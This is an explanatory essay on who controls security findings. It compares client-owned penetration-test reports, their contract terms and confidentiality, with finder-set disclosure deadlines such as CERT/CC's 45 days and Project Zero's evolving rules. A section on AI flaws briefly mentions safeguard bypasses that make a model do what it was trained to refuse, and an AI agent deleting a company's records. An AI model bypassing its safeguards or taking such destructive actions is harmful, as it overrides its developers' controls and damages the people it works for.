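# Who may publish a security finding: client-owned assessments, disclosure deadlines and flaws in AI systems

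## Two ways a flaw is found, and who controls the finding

Vulnerability disclosure means telling others, usually including the public eventually, about a security weakness in software or hardware. Two customs determine who may disclose a weakness. A company that pays for a security test usually owns the report and may keep it secret. A researcher who finds a weakness without being asked to look usually tells the maker privately, waits a fixed time and then publishes. Both customs developed for ordinary software. Developers and researchers now apply them to AI systems, whose weaknesses are often different, and it is not obvious that either custom fits.

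A vulnerability is a weakness in software or hardware that lets an attacker do something its maker did not intend to allow. The vendor is the company or open-source project that makes the product and can fix it, and the finder is the person or team that discovers the weakness. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated the disclosure of vulnerabilities since 1988. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, which it publishes, defines a vulnerability more formally as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. For example, a rule that patients may see only their own appointments is a security policy, even if nobody wrote it down.

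An exploit is software that uses a vulnerability, whether to attack a system or only to demonstrate that the weakness is real. A patch is the vendor's update that removes the weakness. It protects nobody until the organisations that run the product, which CERT/CC calls deployers, install it. People who know of an unpatched vulnerability often keep the details secret for a period called the embargo. The client is the organisation that commissions and pays for a security assessment.

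CERT/CC describes the discovery of a flaw as immediately dividing the world into people who know about it and people who don't. Those who know then have to keep deciding what to do about it and who else to tell. Their answers depend heavily on how the finder came to look for the flaw, as an invented case shows.

Patients book appointments on a hospital's website. The hospital bought the booking software from a vendor that sells the same product to hundreds of other hospitals. A vulnerability in the login page lets anyone open another patient's account without a password by changing one value in the web address, and see which clinic the patient attends and when.

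### A hired tester finds it

The hospital hires a security firm to carry out a penetration test. This is an authorised, time-limited attempt to break into a client's systems, and it ends in a written report. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *CHECK penetration testing* compares such a test to a medical check-up, which picks up high blood pressure before it does any harm.

The hospital and the firm first agree in writing on what the testers may attack and when. Since the hospital did not write the booking software, its permission may not be enough. *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, the UK government's guidance for teams that run public digital services, requires explicit consent from any supplier whose software a team wants to review. NCC Group, a testing firm, uses an authorisation form that makes the client responsible for getting permission from any third party that hosts the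 systems. The government guidance also advises clients to confirm in the agreement that the testers are not liable if the service goes down. At this stage nobody in the story knows of the flaw, including the patients it puts at risk. The hospital decides what the testers will look at and bears the risk of disruption.

On the third day a tester gets in. The tester and a few colleagues now know about the flaw, and they write a report for the hospital. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Reporting* chapter divides such a report into two parts. The executive summary gives managers an overall risk score and a prioritised repair plan. The technical part explains how the testers got in, what level of access they gained and what information they reached. The hospital's engineers need the technical part, but it would be just as useful to an attacker, so the hospital has reason to keep it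 secret even if nothing in it is embarrassing. The UK government wants such reports on its own services marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE and shared with the technical team, the service owner and the senior managers who need to understand the risks.

From here on the hospital decides nearly everything. It cannot rewrite the vendor's code, but it can take the booking page offline, put a filter in front of it, ask the vendor for a patch, or do nothing. It also largely controls whether the vendor hears of the flaw. Under the government guidance, public teams should pass on findings that affect other organisations, either to those organisations' security leads or to the NCSC. A private client may have no comparable instruction and may see little reason to share its findings.

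If the hospital fixes the flaw in its own systems and tells no one, it protects its own patients but leaves those at every other hospital with the same software at risk. The tester may well realise this and still be unable to warn anyone. CERT/CC cautions researchers and penetration testers that a non-disclosure agreement may cover the vulnerabilities they find, and advises them to look into the legal consequences before reporting them.

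### An unhired researcher finds it

Suppose the hospital never commissions a test. A researcher with no connection to it obtains a trial copy of the booking software, installs it on a computer at home and notices the same trick with the web address. The researcher, who alone knows of the flaw, can stay silent, tell the vendor, tell a coordinator (a third party, such as a national computer emergency team, that passes reports between finders and vendors) or publish at once. CERT/CC recommends against both silence and immediate publication, but treats each as a choice the finder is free to make. It tells people who bring it reports that they own the information and are "free to disclose it" on their own "at any time".

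The researcher writes privately to the vendor, naming the affected version, explaining the flaw and including a small exploit as proof. The researcher also gives a date, ninety days away, on which they will publish the finding. This date is called a disclosure deadline, and the practice of telling the vendor privately before telling the public is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

An embargo has begun, and the researcher and the vendor's security staff know of the flaw. The vendor decides how much effort to put into a patch, and the researcher decides whether to move the date if the vendor asks for more time. The hospital, which controlled almost everything in the other version of the story, doesn't know about the flaw and has no say in these decisions, though its patients are as exposed as before. The danger to them is rediscovery, in which someone else, possibly an attacker,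 finds the same flaw independently. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts, warns that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, because malicious actors may find the flaw themselves. Embargoes with many participants are also more likely to leak.

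If a vendor has not answered after about two weeks, CERT/CC suggests that the reporter might turn to a coordinator, which can have its own timetable. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the repair means changing an established standard or a core part of an operating system. It also reserves the right not to publish at all. A researcher who asks CERT/CC for help accepts its authority over what appears on its own website, but remains free to publish elsewhere.

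If things go well, the vendor releases a patch on the agreed day and both sides publish an advisory. Anyone can then learn about the flaw, including attackers, and the decision passes to the hospitals, which must each choose when to install the patch. Patients at hospitals that delay bear the risk. If the ninety days run out with no patch, the researcher publishes anyway. The hospitals then learn about a flaw they can't properly fix, although they can still shut down the booking page. CERT/CC acknowledges that a public warning without a specific remedy can give attackers an advantage until a remedy is available.

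The researcher also runs a personal risk that a hired tester's contract largely removes. Had the researcher tried the trick on the hospital's live website instead of a private copy, a prosecutor might have called it unauthorised access, an offence in Britain under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. In February 2026 Ben Spencer, an opposition spokesman, asked Parliament to require a review of whether legitimate researchers need a statutory defence. In the debate, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026), Spencer cited the campaign group CyberUp's view that the Act inadvertently criminalises vulnerability research. Researchers had hoped for a safe harbour, a promise in law or from a company not to pursue people who follow stated rules. The government's proposal was "much narrower", the policy consultant Jen Ellis told The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Companies can fill part of the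 gap by using model wording from CISA and its partners to authorise good-faith research and promise not to sue. Such a promise does not bind a public prosecutor, but it does put the vendor's permission on public record.

### What makes the difference

The flaw and the harm it could do are the same in both stories, but only the hired tester signed a contract. The client gave the tester permission to attack a live system, protection if the system crashed, and a fee. In return, the tester accepted the client's terms, which commonly include keeping the findings confidential. The unhired researcher received nothing from anyone and made no promises.

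The line between the two is not always clear. Many vendors run a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay for reports of flaws, and a finder who takes part accepts the vendor's terms. If those terms forbid publication, the outsider is in much the same position as the hospital's tester, possibly for a small reward and with no special access. CISA and its partners urge vendors not to impose blanket non-disclosure agreements on people who report flaws, and to check that any outside company running a bounty for them doesn't do so either. Their advice covers researchers who come forward from outside and does not address ordinary penetration-testing contracts.

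Some of the contrast also comes from what people are testing. CERT/CC's *Products and Instances* distinguishes a product from an instance of it, like a model of car from a particular car. The booking software is a product, and the copy on the hospital's server is an instance. Penetration tests mostly examine instances. A tester may well find that the hospital's own staff set a permission wrongly, in which case the product is sound and no other hospital has the problem. Publishing that finding would give other hospitals little they could act on and would show attackers which hospital to target. An independent researcher with a trial copy is examining the product, and a flaw there can affect every unpatched instance, though some may be safe because of how their owners configured them.

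So a person can consistently want secrecy for a flaw in one misconfigured server and publication for a flaw in a product. CERT/CC notes that public disclosure is less common for flaws in particular installations, which operators can often fix on the spot. Much of the apparent conflict between the two customs disappears once these two kinds of flaw are separated. It remains in cases like the login bypass, where a tester under contract to one client comes across a flaw that affects everyone who uses the product.

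### Flaws in AI systems

AI strains the vocabulary before it strains the rules. A vulnerability in the classic sense breaks a security policy. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, a proposal for a common system for reporting problems with AI, use the broader word "flaw" and extend the definition to policies about safety and other undesirable effects of using the system. Nobody need have acted maliciously, and no harm need have happened yet. An AI flaw, then, is any unwanted behaviour or weakness of an AI system that can cause harm. The main kinds are these:

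- An ordinary software bug in an AI product, such as a chatbot website that shows one customer another customer's conversations.
- A safeguard bypass, which is an input or method that makes a model do what its developer has trained or configured it to refuse.
- Leakage of training data, as when a model reproduces a private person's address from the text it learned from.
- A dangerous capability, meaning that a model can do something seriously harmful, for instance give effective help with a biological weapon.
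- Harmful conduct by an AI agent, a system that acts through tools such as email or a web browser and might, say, delete a company's records while tidying up.

Either hospital story would apply almost unchanged to the software bug, but the other flaws fit less well. It is hard to say what would count as a patch for a dangerous capability. Longpre and colleagues also point out that some flaws affect many developers' models, so a finder who writes to one company has not warned the rest.

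The parties' roles also differ with AI systems. The hospital commissioned a test of its own installation of someone else's product. An AI developer that hires an outside evaluator (an organisation other than the developer that tests or reviews an AI system) is typically both client and vendor, and often runs the service too. The report it owns describes the model that the public uses. The developer can therefore hardly argue that the report concerns only its own premises, an argument that does much to excuse secrecy about a badly configured server.

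### The positions and where they part

There are broadly three views of who should control a finding. The first is that the client who commissioned and paid for the assessment may share the report, shorten it or withhold it. The second is that the finder should set a publication date when reporting the flaw and publish then, whether or not the flaw has been fixed. The third is that publication should be decided by agreement between the finder and the vendor, or by a public authority that can weigh the interests of third parties.

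Working policies tend to mix these approaches. CERT/CC has a 45-day deadline, but it negotiates with vendors and bases its final decision on what it considers the community's best interests. CISA and its partners accept a fixed period, a minimum or maximum, or a default that the parties then negotiate. The differences become clear when the parties can't agree and someone has to decide.

Much of the disagreement depends on four questions, and evidence could at least partly answer most of them. The first is whether deadlines speed up fixes. If vendors would patch just as fast without them, publishing on a fixed date exposes users without getting them a fix any sooner. The second is whether owners suppress bad reports. Client control looks much better if companies mostly act on what they learn and warn others who need to know. The third is whether anyone can fix AI flaws within a deadline. A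 deadline makes sense when a patch takes weeks, but less so when the remedy is to retrain a model or when no remedy is known. The fourth is whether outsiders can get access without giving the developer a veto over what they publish. The hired tester had to accept silence in exchange for access, and if developers will open their systems on no other terms, a rule that forbids the veto may leave outsiders with less to report.

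## The case for letting the client own the report

Testing contracts are more complicated than people in the trade suggest when they say that the client owns the report. British testing firms that sell to the public sector post their standard terms on a government marketplace, and three sets show what a client gets for its money: NCC Group's *Terms and Conditions for the Supply of Services (UK)* (2022), Secarma's *Standard Security Testing Terms and Conditions* (2025) and CODA Security's *Standard Terms and Conditions* (2025). A client with enough bargaining power can negotiate changes to these terms. Sprintlaw's *Penetration Testing Agreements*, a legal guide for UK businesses, recommends settling in the contract who owns the report, the findings and the working papers.

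### What each side gets

NCC Group keeps the intellectual property in whatever it creates during the work, including the report, and gives the client a licence to use it. Secarma also keeps the copyright in its report, but it gives the client all intellectual property rights in the test results, which it defines to include confidential information. In effect, the client owns the findings but not the wording. Pentest Limited's *Terms & Conditions* make the same split. CODA Security also keeps its rights, but its licence lets the client use the report indefinitely in the normal course of business. NCC Group's Australian *Short Form Terms and Conditions for the Supply of Consultancy Services* (2025) come closest to outright client ownership, because they transfer to the client, on payment, the rights in any new work that relates solely to that client.

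Copyright protects the text of a report, but the confidentiality clause stops a tester from describing a flaw in different words. NCC Group and its client each promise not to disclose confidential information that the other has entrusted to them, which for the client includes its network layout, passwords and private encryption keys. Pentest Limited's promise expires three years after the contract ends, but by then the firm should have destroyed the client's confidential information and confirmed this in writing.

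The client accepts restrictions as well. NCC Group's client may give the complete, unmodified report to outsiders who need it to support the client, such as a regulator, an insurer or an IT supplier, if they keep it confidential and don't compete with NCC Group. The client needs the firm's written consent to share a summary, which the firm can't unreasonably refuse. These conditions make it harder for a client to remove the unfavourable pages and share the rest. NCC Group expressly does not consent to general publication. Secarma's client may use the report only internally unless Secarma agrees otherwise, and may never pass it to another penetration-testing firm. Under terms like these, neither side can publish the report without the other's consent.

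Even the organisation whose systems were tested may not see the report. Companies sometimes buy a test on behalf of another organisation, such as a subsidiary. NCC Group requires the buyer to tell that organisation that the buyer will decide whether to show it the report.

Testing firms are also careful about how their names are used. NCC Group's 2022 terms require each side to get the other's consent before publicly announcing that the work is taking place. Lam's *Exchanging and sharing of assessment results* (2010) is a post for the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security monitoring group. In a comment on the post, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser warned that testers may not want their brand used to vouch for a client's security, and may forbid the client to reveal who did the assessment when sharing the report.

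Firms differ in how long they keep what they learn about a client. NCC Group accepts no duty to retain a client's confidential information after the work ends. QinetiQ's *Terms & Conditions for Penetration Testing Services* (2024) let the client choose whether the firm deletes the data it captured or archives it, normally for no more than ten years. When CODA Security works under CHECK, the NCSC's scheme for approved testers, it keeps reports for up to seven years and makes them available to the NCSC for checks on the quality of the testing, unless the system or the report is too sensitive. Outside such schemes, the client may well have the only lasting copy of the report.

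Testers want secrecy partly to limit their own liability. A firm that has priced a week's work for one client does not want to answer to everyone who might later read the report. NCC Group caps its total liability at £2 million, with lower limits for particular kinds of loss. The cap is £1 million at Secarma and £5 million at CODA Security, while QinetiQ will pay no more than the price of the work or £100,000, whichever is less. These caps limit what the client can claim, and the firms also try to prevent claims by anyone else. NCC Group allows outsiders to see a report only if they acknowledge that the firm owes them no duty of care. Armor's *Penetration Testing Supplemental Terms and Conditions* disclaim all liability for decisions that third parties make in reliance on a report.

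### When the client will not fix a serious flaw

If a tester finds something dangerous and the client decides to leave it alone, the tester must first make sure that the client understands the danger. CODA Security promises to report any high-risk issue within two working days of finishing the test, if the client is available, without waiting for the written report. But it calls its risk ratings advisory, partly because the client may have other protections that the testers could not see. Under a Northern Ireland supplier's *Terms & Conditions*, the client makes whichever recommended repairs it considers necessary, and gets a free retest if it does so and asks within 90 days.

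Include Security's *Misinterpreted*, a testing firm's guide to reading its reports, defends the client's right to refuse a repair. Testers do not know the client's budget, plans or tolerance for risk, and a repair can cost more than it is worth to the business. Include Security encourages clients to write down their reasons for accepting a risk and includes them in a follow-up report. The argument is sensible for the business's own losses, but less convincing for the hospital with the faulty booking page, because the patients bear much of the risk and have no part in the decision.

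The tester has another option if the flaw is in someone else's product. The "Industry Notifications" clause in NCC Group's *Service Module Continuous Penetration Testing Services* (2026) lets the firm tell a software vendor that a critical vulnerability exists, but only if it reasonably believes that the vendor needs to know to prevent harm to other users and that telling the vendor is generally in the public interest. The firm will not give the vendor anything that might identify the client. Trustmarque's *Security Testing Services Special Terms and Conditions* contain an almost identical clause.

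A firm working for the hospital on these terms could probably tell the maker of the booking software about the login bypass. This is uncertain because the last sentence of the clause forbids any notification that would breach the firm's duty of confidentiality to the client, unless the law requires it. The clause would be nearly useless if every flaw a tester found were confidential, but a client could still argue that a flaw in its own login page is. Even on a generous reading, the firm has no duty to notify anyone, may reveal only that the vulnerability exists, and gets no power to set a deadline for the vendor.

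If the client wrote the faulty software itself, there is no separate vendor to tell, and the tester has to look for an exception to the confidentiality clause. NCC Group's 2022 terms exempt disclosure "in the national interest", and its *Short Form Terms and Conditions for the Supply of Services* (2024) extend this to the "national or public interest". Both also let the firm inform regulators and government bodies where necessary, provided it does what it reasonably can to have them keep the information confidential. Secarma has no public-interest exception, but it may disclose a client's secrets if a law, a court or a stock exchange requires it to, and it must tell the client first. QinetiQ likewise allows for exceptional cases where the law obliges it to report something about captured data to a public authority.

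So a hired tester can press the client and can sometimes alert a vendor or an authority. In these contracts, only NCC Group's "public interest" exception might allow a public warning, and a tester who relied on it would risk a court disagreeing.

### The documents and who reads them

A test can produce several documents, and most outsiders see only the shorter ones.

- The full report, technical findings included, goes to the client's engineers. Regulators, auditors and large customers sometimes ask for it too.
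- The executive summary can go to outsiders on its own. Lam thought a good one was enough for most of them if it explained the methods and outlined the vulnerabilities.
- The remediation report, or retest letter, records which flaws the testers have confirmed as fixed. Include Security's version also records which risks the client chose to accept, and the firm considers good remediation reports a better sign of security than an initial report with no findings.
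- The attestation is a short letter confirming that a firm tested a particular system on particular dates. It contains little or no technical detail, so a company can give it to prospective customers at little risk.

Lam found in 2010 that the industry had no standard for sharing results and that companies decided case by case. Lam also noticed that the less experienced the recipients were, the more they wanted the whole report, because they could not judge a system's security from the summary.

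Some industries have since made parts of this compulsory. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) requires businesses that handle card data to have a penetration test at least once a year and after any significant change, repair the exploitable weaknesses, test again, and keep the results for at least twelve months. If an independent assessor checks compliance, they examine those results. The business's bank normally receives the assessor's verdict but not the test report, and shoppers receive neither. Companies that host many customers' systems must also let those customers run an external penetration test or show them evidence from tests the company has had done.

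Banks have to show more, because their supervisors take part in the test. In CBEST, the Bank of England's scheme, testers imitate real attackers against the live systems behind a bank's most important services. The supervisors follow the exercise, see the results and monitor the repairs. TIBER-EU, the European Central Bank's framework, works in a similar way. Since January 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required such tests, normally every three years, from the financial firms that authorities select. The firm gives its authority a summary of the relevant findings, a repair plan and evidence that it ran the test properly. The authority then issues an attestation, which lets supervisors in other member states recognise the test. The Bank of England publishes common weaknesses from CBEST tests without naming the banks, so depositors can't tell what was found at their own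 bank.

These rules take away some of the client's control without making anything public. The client must show its results to someone with the authority to demand repairs, and that person keeps them confidential.

### Why clients and testers want secrecy

The most obvious reason to let the client own the report is that an attacker could use it. Lam compared such a report to a treasure map. Fixing the flaws quickly reduces the danger but still takes time. Lam imagined regulators arriving the day after a test and asking for the latest results, when the report still listed many unfixed flaws. The client would have to hand it over. If the client also had to publish the report on a fixed date, attackers could exploit any flaws it hadn't fixed by then.

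A second reason is that testers find more when the client helps them by creating accounts for every type of user, supplying documentation and showing them the source code. Include Security lists a lack of source code and missing test accounts among the reasons why a test may turn up very little. No sensible hospital would give that kind of help with its patient records system to a stranger who was free to publish the results. Defenders of client control can therefore argue that secrecy often makes the discovery possible. The independent researcher with a trial copy of the booking software would never have seen the badly set permission on one of the hospital's internal servers.

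Fear of publicity could also change what clients ask for, since they decide which systems the testers examine and how many days to pay for. Include Security opens its article with a client protesting that it can't show the report to its customers and needs a clean one. That client was worried only about its customers, but if publication were the rule, every client would also worry about competitors, journalists and attackers. A client could then, without lying, leave its oldest system out of the test, pay for three days instead of ten, or skip the test altogether if no rule required one.

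Finally, defenders of secrecy can point out that most findings concern a single installation, which only its owner can fix.

These arguments do not all justify the same amount of secrecy. A report is much less useful to attackers once the client has repaired the flaws, so the treasure-map argument is a good reason to delay publication and remove network details, but a weaker reason for permanent silence. The point about single installations does not cover cases like the login bypass, and the notification clauses suggest that some testing firms accept this. The argument about access and candour is the hardest to answer, but it is also hard to test, because nobody can count the flaws that testers would have found in tests that clients never ordered. For now it rests mainly on the incentives and on what testers report about nervous clients. The incentives are strong enough that any rule requiring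 publication would have to address them, perhaps by making the test compulsory and fixing its minimum scope.

### What a clean report can hide

A report with few findings may mean that the system is secure. Include Security says this happens, especially when a company has tested the same code repeatedly and changed little in between. But the firm also gives other explanations. The testers may not have been very good, or the client may have let them look at only a small part of the system. The client may have paid for only one week on a very large application. Features may not have worked in the test environment, or it may have had no realistic data.

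The contracts contain similar warnings. Pentest Limited's clients accept that a test cut short to suit them is incomplete. CODA Security treats its report as an assessment of security at one point in time, not before or after, and does not guarantee that it will find every problem. The Northern Ireland supplier's *Terms & Conditions* exclude liability for vulnerabilities that its testers miss.

The hospital might send a partner clinic a one-page summary listing no high-risk issues. The testers may have spent ten days on the booking system with the source code and an account for every type of user, or two days looking at the public pages without an account. The clinic can't tell which unless the summary includes the scope and method. It also can't tell whether the hospital accepted a risk that the clinic would have refused, or whether another firm tested the same system last year and found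 something worse. The clinic could answer some of these questions from a full report, but not the last one. A clinic that wanted to rely on the result would do better to ask for the scope, the number of days, the access the testers had and the remediation report than to ask whether the result was clean.

A client may agree to a more searching test if the report will stay secret, but secrecy also makes it hard for anyone else to know whether the client agreed to one. The letter a client sends out can look much the same whether the client is serious about security or only wants a certificate.

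### Reports that clients choose to publish

Some clients publish their reports anyway. Virtual private network (VPN) providers, which route customers' internet traffic through their own servers, often release reports from well-known testing firms. VPN customers are paying for privacy but can't see what happens on those servers, so an outsider's findings are worth more to them than the provider's assurances.

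Open-source projects have a different reason to publish. Anyone can already read their code, so a report gives away less, and many organisations that run the software can use the findings. StackHPC, for instance, published the results of a test of its Azimuth and Zenith applications. The test ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and covered the web applications, their architecture and the infrastructure underneath. The foundation behind Kubernetes, open-source software for running programs across many servers, has released outside audits of it, including one by NCC Group. A willing client can therefore negotiate away the ban on publication in the firm's standard terms.

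Public reports also help testers. Prospective clients sometimes ask to see an earlier report before they choose a firm, but earlier clients rarely want to share theirs. A tester can show a public report without breaching confidentiality, and other engineers can learn from it.

Some companies agree to have their security reports published, which weakens the argument that a full report is always too dangerous to release. They usually wait until they have dealt with the findings, and they can withhold passages that would still help an attacker. But these companies expected to gain from publishing and knew the results when they decided, so their reports reveal little about the unpublished ones. The published reports also don't show that clients would be as open with testers if they had to promise publication before the test began.

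### People outside the contract

The main objection to client control is that the people at risk may never hear of the danger. The hospital's patients did not commission the test and can't ask for the report, and neither can patients at the other hospitals that use the same software. Defenders of client control usually reply that the law and other contracts already protect such people.

One protection is the duty to report breaches. Under EU and UK data protection law, an organisation must normally tell its regulator within 72 hours of discovering a personal data breach, and must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. The duty begins only once a breach has happened, so if the hospital knows about the login bypass but has no sign that an attacker has used it, it may have nothing to report. Patients would hear about the flaw only after it had harmed them.

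Customers can also bargain for information. Include Security notes that many organisations require evidence of independent testing before they buy a product or service. A large customer can demand a full report, or the right to carry out an audit, as a condition of the sale. Such rights are often modest. NCC Group's clients, for example, may audit how it handles personal data on their behalf once a year, unless they suspect a breach. They must give at least ten working days' notice and may take up no more than two days of the firm's time. A hospital might negotiate better terms with its software vendor, but a patient booking an appointment can't negotiate.

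That leaves the regulators, who can act for people with no bargaining power. This can work well, as it does in the banking schemes, where the supervisor sees the results, understands them and can insist on repairs. It works less well where the regulator has to know what to ask for. One reader of Lam's post advised giving auditors and regulators exactly what they requested and no more, and joked that a 250-page technical report would stop them ever asking again. Many industries have no equivalent of CBEST. Some clients also have their lawyers commission the test, hoping that legal privilege will keep the report out of court.

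All three replies work best when the flaw is in the systems of one organisation, whose customers can ask questions and whose supervisor knows its business. They do much less for the other hospitals that run the same booking software. Those hospitals have no contract with the client, their regulator may not know that the test took place, and they have suffered no breach that anyone must report. Unless the client or the tester chooses to tell the vendor, they must wait until someone else finds the flaw.

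## The case for a fixed deadline after which the finder publishes

If an independent researcher is the next person to find the login bypass, patients at all the hospitals depend on what that researcher does with it. Supporters of disclosure deadlines adopted that rule after two other practices had disappointed them.

### From mailing lists to a 90-day rule

In the 1990s many finders practised full disclosure, which means giving everybody the details of a flaw at the same time. They posted to public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which vendors, system administrators and attackers all read. Google's security team summarised the reasoning in *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010): attackers may already be using the flaw, so administrators need to know at once, and publicity makes the vendor hurry. The rival custom, which its supporters called responsible disclosure, was to tell the vendor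 privately and publish only when the vendor had dealt with the problem.

CERT/CC chose a position between the two. In *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Hernan (2000) told Bugtraq's readers that CERT/CC would apply a 45-day deadline from 9 October 2000. Government Technology reported that the centre would still not publish exploits. The wording of CERT/CC's policy was almost the same in 2026. CERT/CC considers 45 days already hard for a large organisation to meet and doubts that a shorter period would help. It also objects to keeping unfixed flaws quiet because, in its experience, finders who see no responsible route to publication often feel they must publish on their own to force the vendor to act.

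Google's team complained in 2010 that vendors were using the word "responsible" to delay repairs indefinitely, sometimes for years, while attackers found the same flaws with the same tools. Google proposed a limit of 60 days for critical flaws in widely used software, and supported researchers who set deadlines based on how difficult the repair was. Its engineers later added a seven-day limit for flaws that attackers were already using. In a statement quoted in Dark Reading's *Google Sets New 'Aggressive' 7-Day Deadline For Vendors To Reveal Or Fix*, they accepted that a week might be too short to produce a patch, but thought it long enough to advise users to switch a service off or restrict access to it.

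In July 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a full-time team that looks for flaws in any software that many people depend on, including its competitors' products. In *Announcing Project Zero*, Evans (2014) promised to report each flaw only to the vendor and to record it in a database that the public could eventually read. Evans wrote of getting fixes to users in "a reasonable time" but gave no number. The team settled on publishing each flaw after 90 days, or on the day of the fix if that came first. Google (2015) called this a middle-of-the-road choice and extended it to the rest of the company's researchers. CERT/CC allowed 45 days, Yahoo allowed 90, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, allowed 120.

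### Why the date has to be automatic

Repairing the login bypass costs the vendor money, because its engineers have to write a patch, test it on every version that hospitals still run, and put off other work. If the vendor delays, patients bear most of the danger, and the vendor may lose no customers while the flaw stays secret. A vendor that considers only its own finances will therefore take longer than patients would want.

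In an FAQ last updated in July 2025, Google's Project Zero (2019) says the company's researchers let vendors decide when to publish for more than a decade. It reports that many fixes took over six months and that some reported flaws were never fixed.

The prospect of publication gives the vendor a reason to hurry, because hospitals will call to ask what is being done and competitors will mention the advisory when the next contract comes up. But the vendor has to believe that the finder will publish, and it has some reason to doubt this. If there is no patch the day before the deadline, publishing will put patients at risk, and the finder presumably reported the flaw to protect them. The vendor can ask for a two-week extension, and then for another.

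An invented example shows how much this doubt matters. Suppose that hurrying the repair would cost the vendor £100,000, and that publication of an unfixed flaw would cost it £150,000 in lost business. Neither figure includes the harm to patients. If publication is certain, hurrying is cheaper. If the vendor thinks there is an even chance that the finder will relent, waiting costs it £75,000 on average, so it does better to wait.

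The finder has to commit in advance to publishing when the deadline passes. Willis (2020), announcing a change to Project Zero's rules, wrote that the team wanted to apply its deadlines "in a deterministic manner without fear or favour" to show that it meant what it said. Publication also can't depend on the vendor's consent, because a vendor that could block it by refusing would have little to fear from the deadline.

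The drawback of this policy is that the finder must sometimes publish a flaw that users can't yet fix, so that vendors keep believing the threat to publish others. Project Zero argued that this did little harm. By its count, vendors had met the deadline for 95.5% of its reports, and it thought publishing the few exceptions gave attackers little help. Most of its reports described only one part of a working attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have managed without the report. A patch also tended to arrive soon after a missed deadline.

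That reassurance has weakened. Silvanovich (2026), writing for the same team in *Policy and Disclosure*, reports that large language models now help attackers exploit flaws much faster. The reassurance never applied very well to the login bypass, which anyone who can edit a web address can use. Project Zero itself listed design flaws and logic errors, which take little further work to exploit, among the things opportunistic attackers wait for.

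Deadlines can also be justified as a way to protect users, without any threat to vendors. In a clarification added to its 2010 article, Google denied that the 60 days were meant to punish slow vendors. It had asked how long a critical flaw could stay open before users were better off knowing about it, so that they could disable a service or restrict access. The hospital could close its booking page and return to telephone bookings, but only if it knew about the flaw.

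This second argument supports publishing less detail. A warning with advice on what to switch off would help the hospital even without an exploit, and CERT/CC's practice comes close to that. Project Zero, however, releases the code that demonstrates a flaw. It maintains that the code rarely works as an attack without considerable extra effort, and that defenders need it to check whether a patch works.

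### Adjustments from 2015 to 2025

Project Zero has changed its rules several times, mostly to deal with problems with timing around the release of a fix. Some vendors release patches on a monthly schedule, and in one case a patch was due two days after the deadline. In February 2015 Google introduced a 14-day grace period for vendors that said before the deadline that they would release a patch on a specific day within that period. Deadlines that fell on a weekend or a US public holiday moved to the next working day. These changes gave vendors some flexibility, within limits they knew beforehand.

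The original rule could penalise vendors for patching quickly. If a vendor released a patch on day 20, the details could be published immediately, before many users had installed it. In the next change, from January 2020, Willis and colleagues held all details until day 90 unless the vendor agreed to release them earlier. A vendor that patched on day 20 would then have 70 days to get the patch installed. The team also hoped the change would lead to more thorough repairs, because vendors had too often blocked the exact attack in the report without removing its cause, so attackers could get around the patch with a small change.

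Willis (2021) reported no significant shift in how quickly vendors produced patches after a year in which they were promised extra time, and vendors still worried that flaws would be published before most users had updated. This is modest evidence that the threat of a deadline influences vendors more than a reward for patching before it, although it covers only one team's reports over one year.

Project Zero then adopted a rule it called "90+30". If the vendor fixed the flaw within 90 days, the team published 30 days after the fix, and if not, it published on day 90. The grace period remained but counted toward the 30 days, so a flaw fixed on day 100 became public on day 120. Willis acknowledged that defenders would wait longer for the details they needed to test patches and detect attacks. He presented the generous terms as a starting point and expected to move to 84 and 28 days in 2022,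 partly because multiples of seven would keep deadlines off weekends. Project Zero never made that reduction, and 90+30 stayed in force until November 2026.

In July 2025 the team began announcing reports within about a week of contacting the vendor, long before it published any details of the flaws. Each announcement names the vendor and the product and gives the dates of the report and the deadline. Willis wanted the announcements to help companies that build on other people's software. Suppose the booking system relies on a login library made by another company. That company may finish a patch in a month, but patients stay exposed until the booking vendor has added the patch to its own product and the hospitals have installed it. The booking vendor can start asking questions as soon as it sees the announcement.

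In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) liked the added pressure on vendors but feared the new policy would cause needless panic if nobody knew how severe a flaw was. He also noted that Google is not a neutral finder, because it benefits when customers lose confidence in its competitors' products. A reader replied that half of the flaws then listed under the new rule were in Google's own products. A uniform deadline partly addresses Google's conflict of interest. Google can still choose whose software to examine, but it can't quietly give a friendly vendor more time than a rival.

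### Full X and the end of negotiation

On 13 November 2026 Project Zero adopted the simplest version so far, which it calls "Full X". It publishes a flaw X days after reporting it, whether or not the flaw has been fixed. X is now 90 and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Full X removes the grace period and, as Zorz (2026) notes in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*, the extra month for installing patches.

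The team gives three reasons, all connected with language models. Other people, including attackers, are now more likely to find the same flaw during the embargo. Attackers can also work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Silvanovich therefore sees little use in withholding details for a month after the patch, and thinks the delay can give users a false sense of secrecy. Finally, Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year.

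The increase in volume ended negotiation. Under the old rules, the publication date depended on whether a flaw counted as fixed, which is often hard to judge from outside. The repaired code may run only on the vendor's own servers, where the finder can't inspect it, or the vendor may have switched off the affected feature without repairing anything. Project Zero often exchanged several messages with a vendor over a single report before they agreed. It will still check whether vendors have fixed the flaws it reports and tell them if they haven't, but the date no longer depends on the answer, so both sides can use software to manage the dates.

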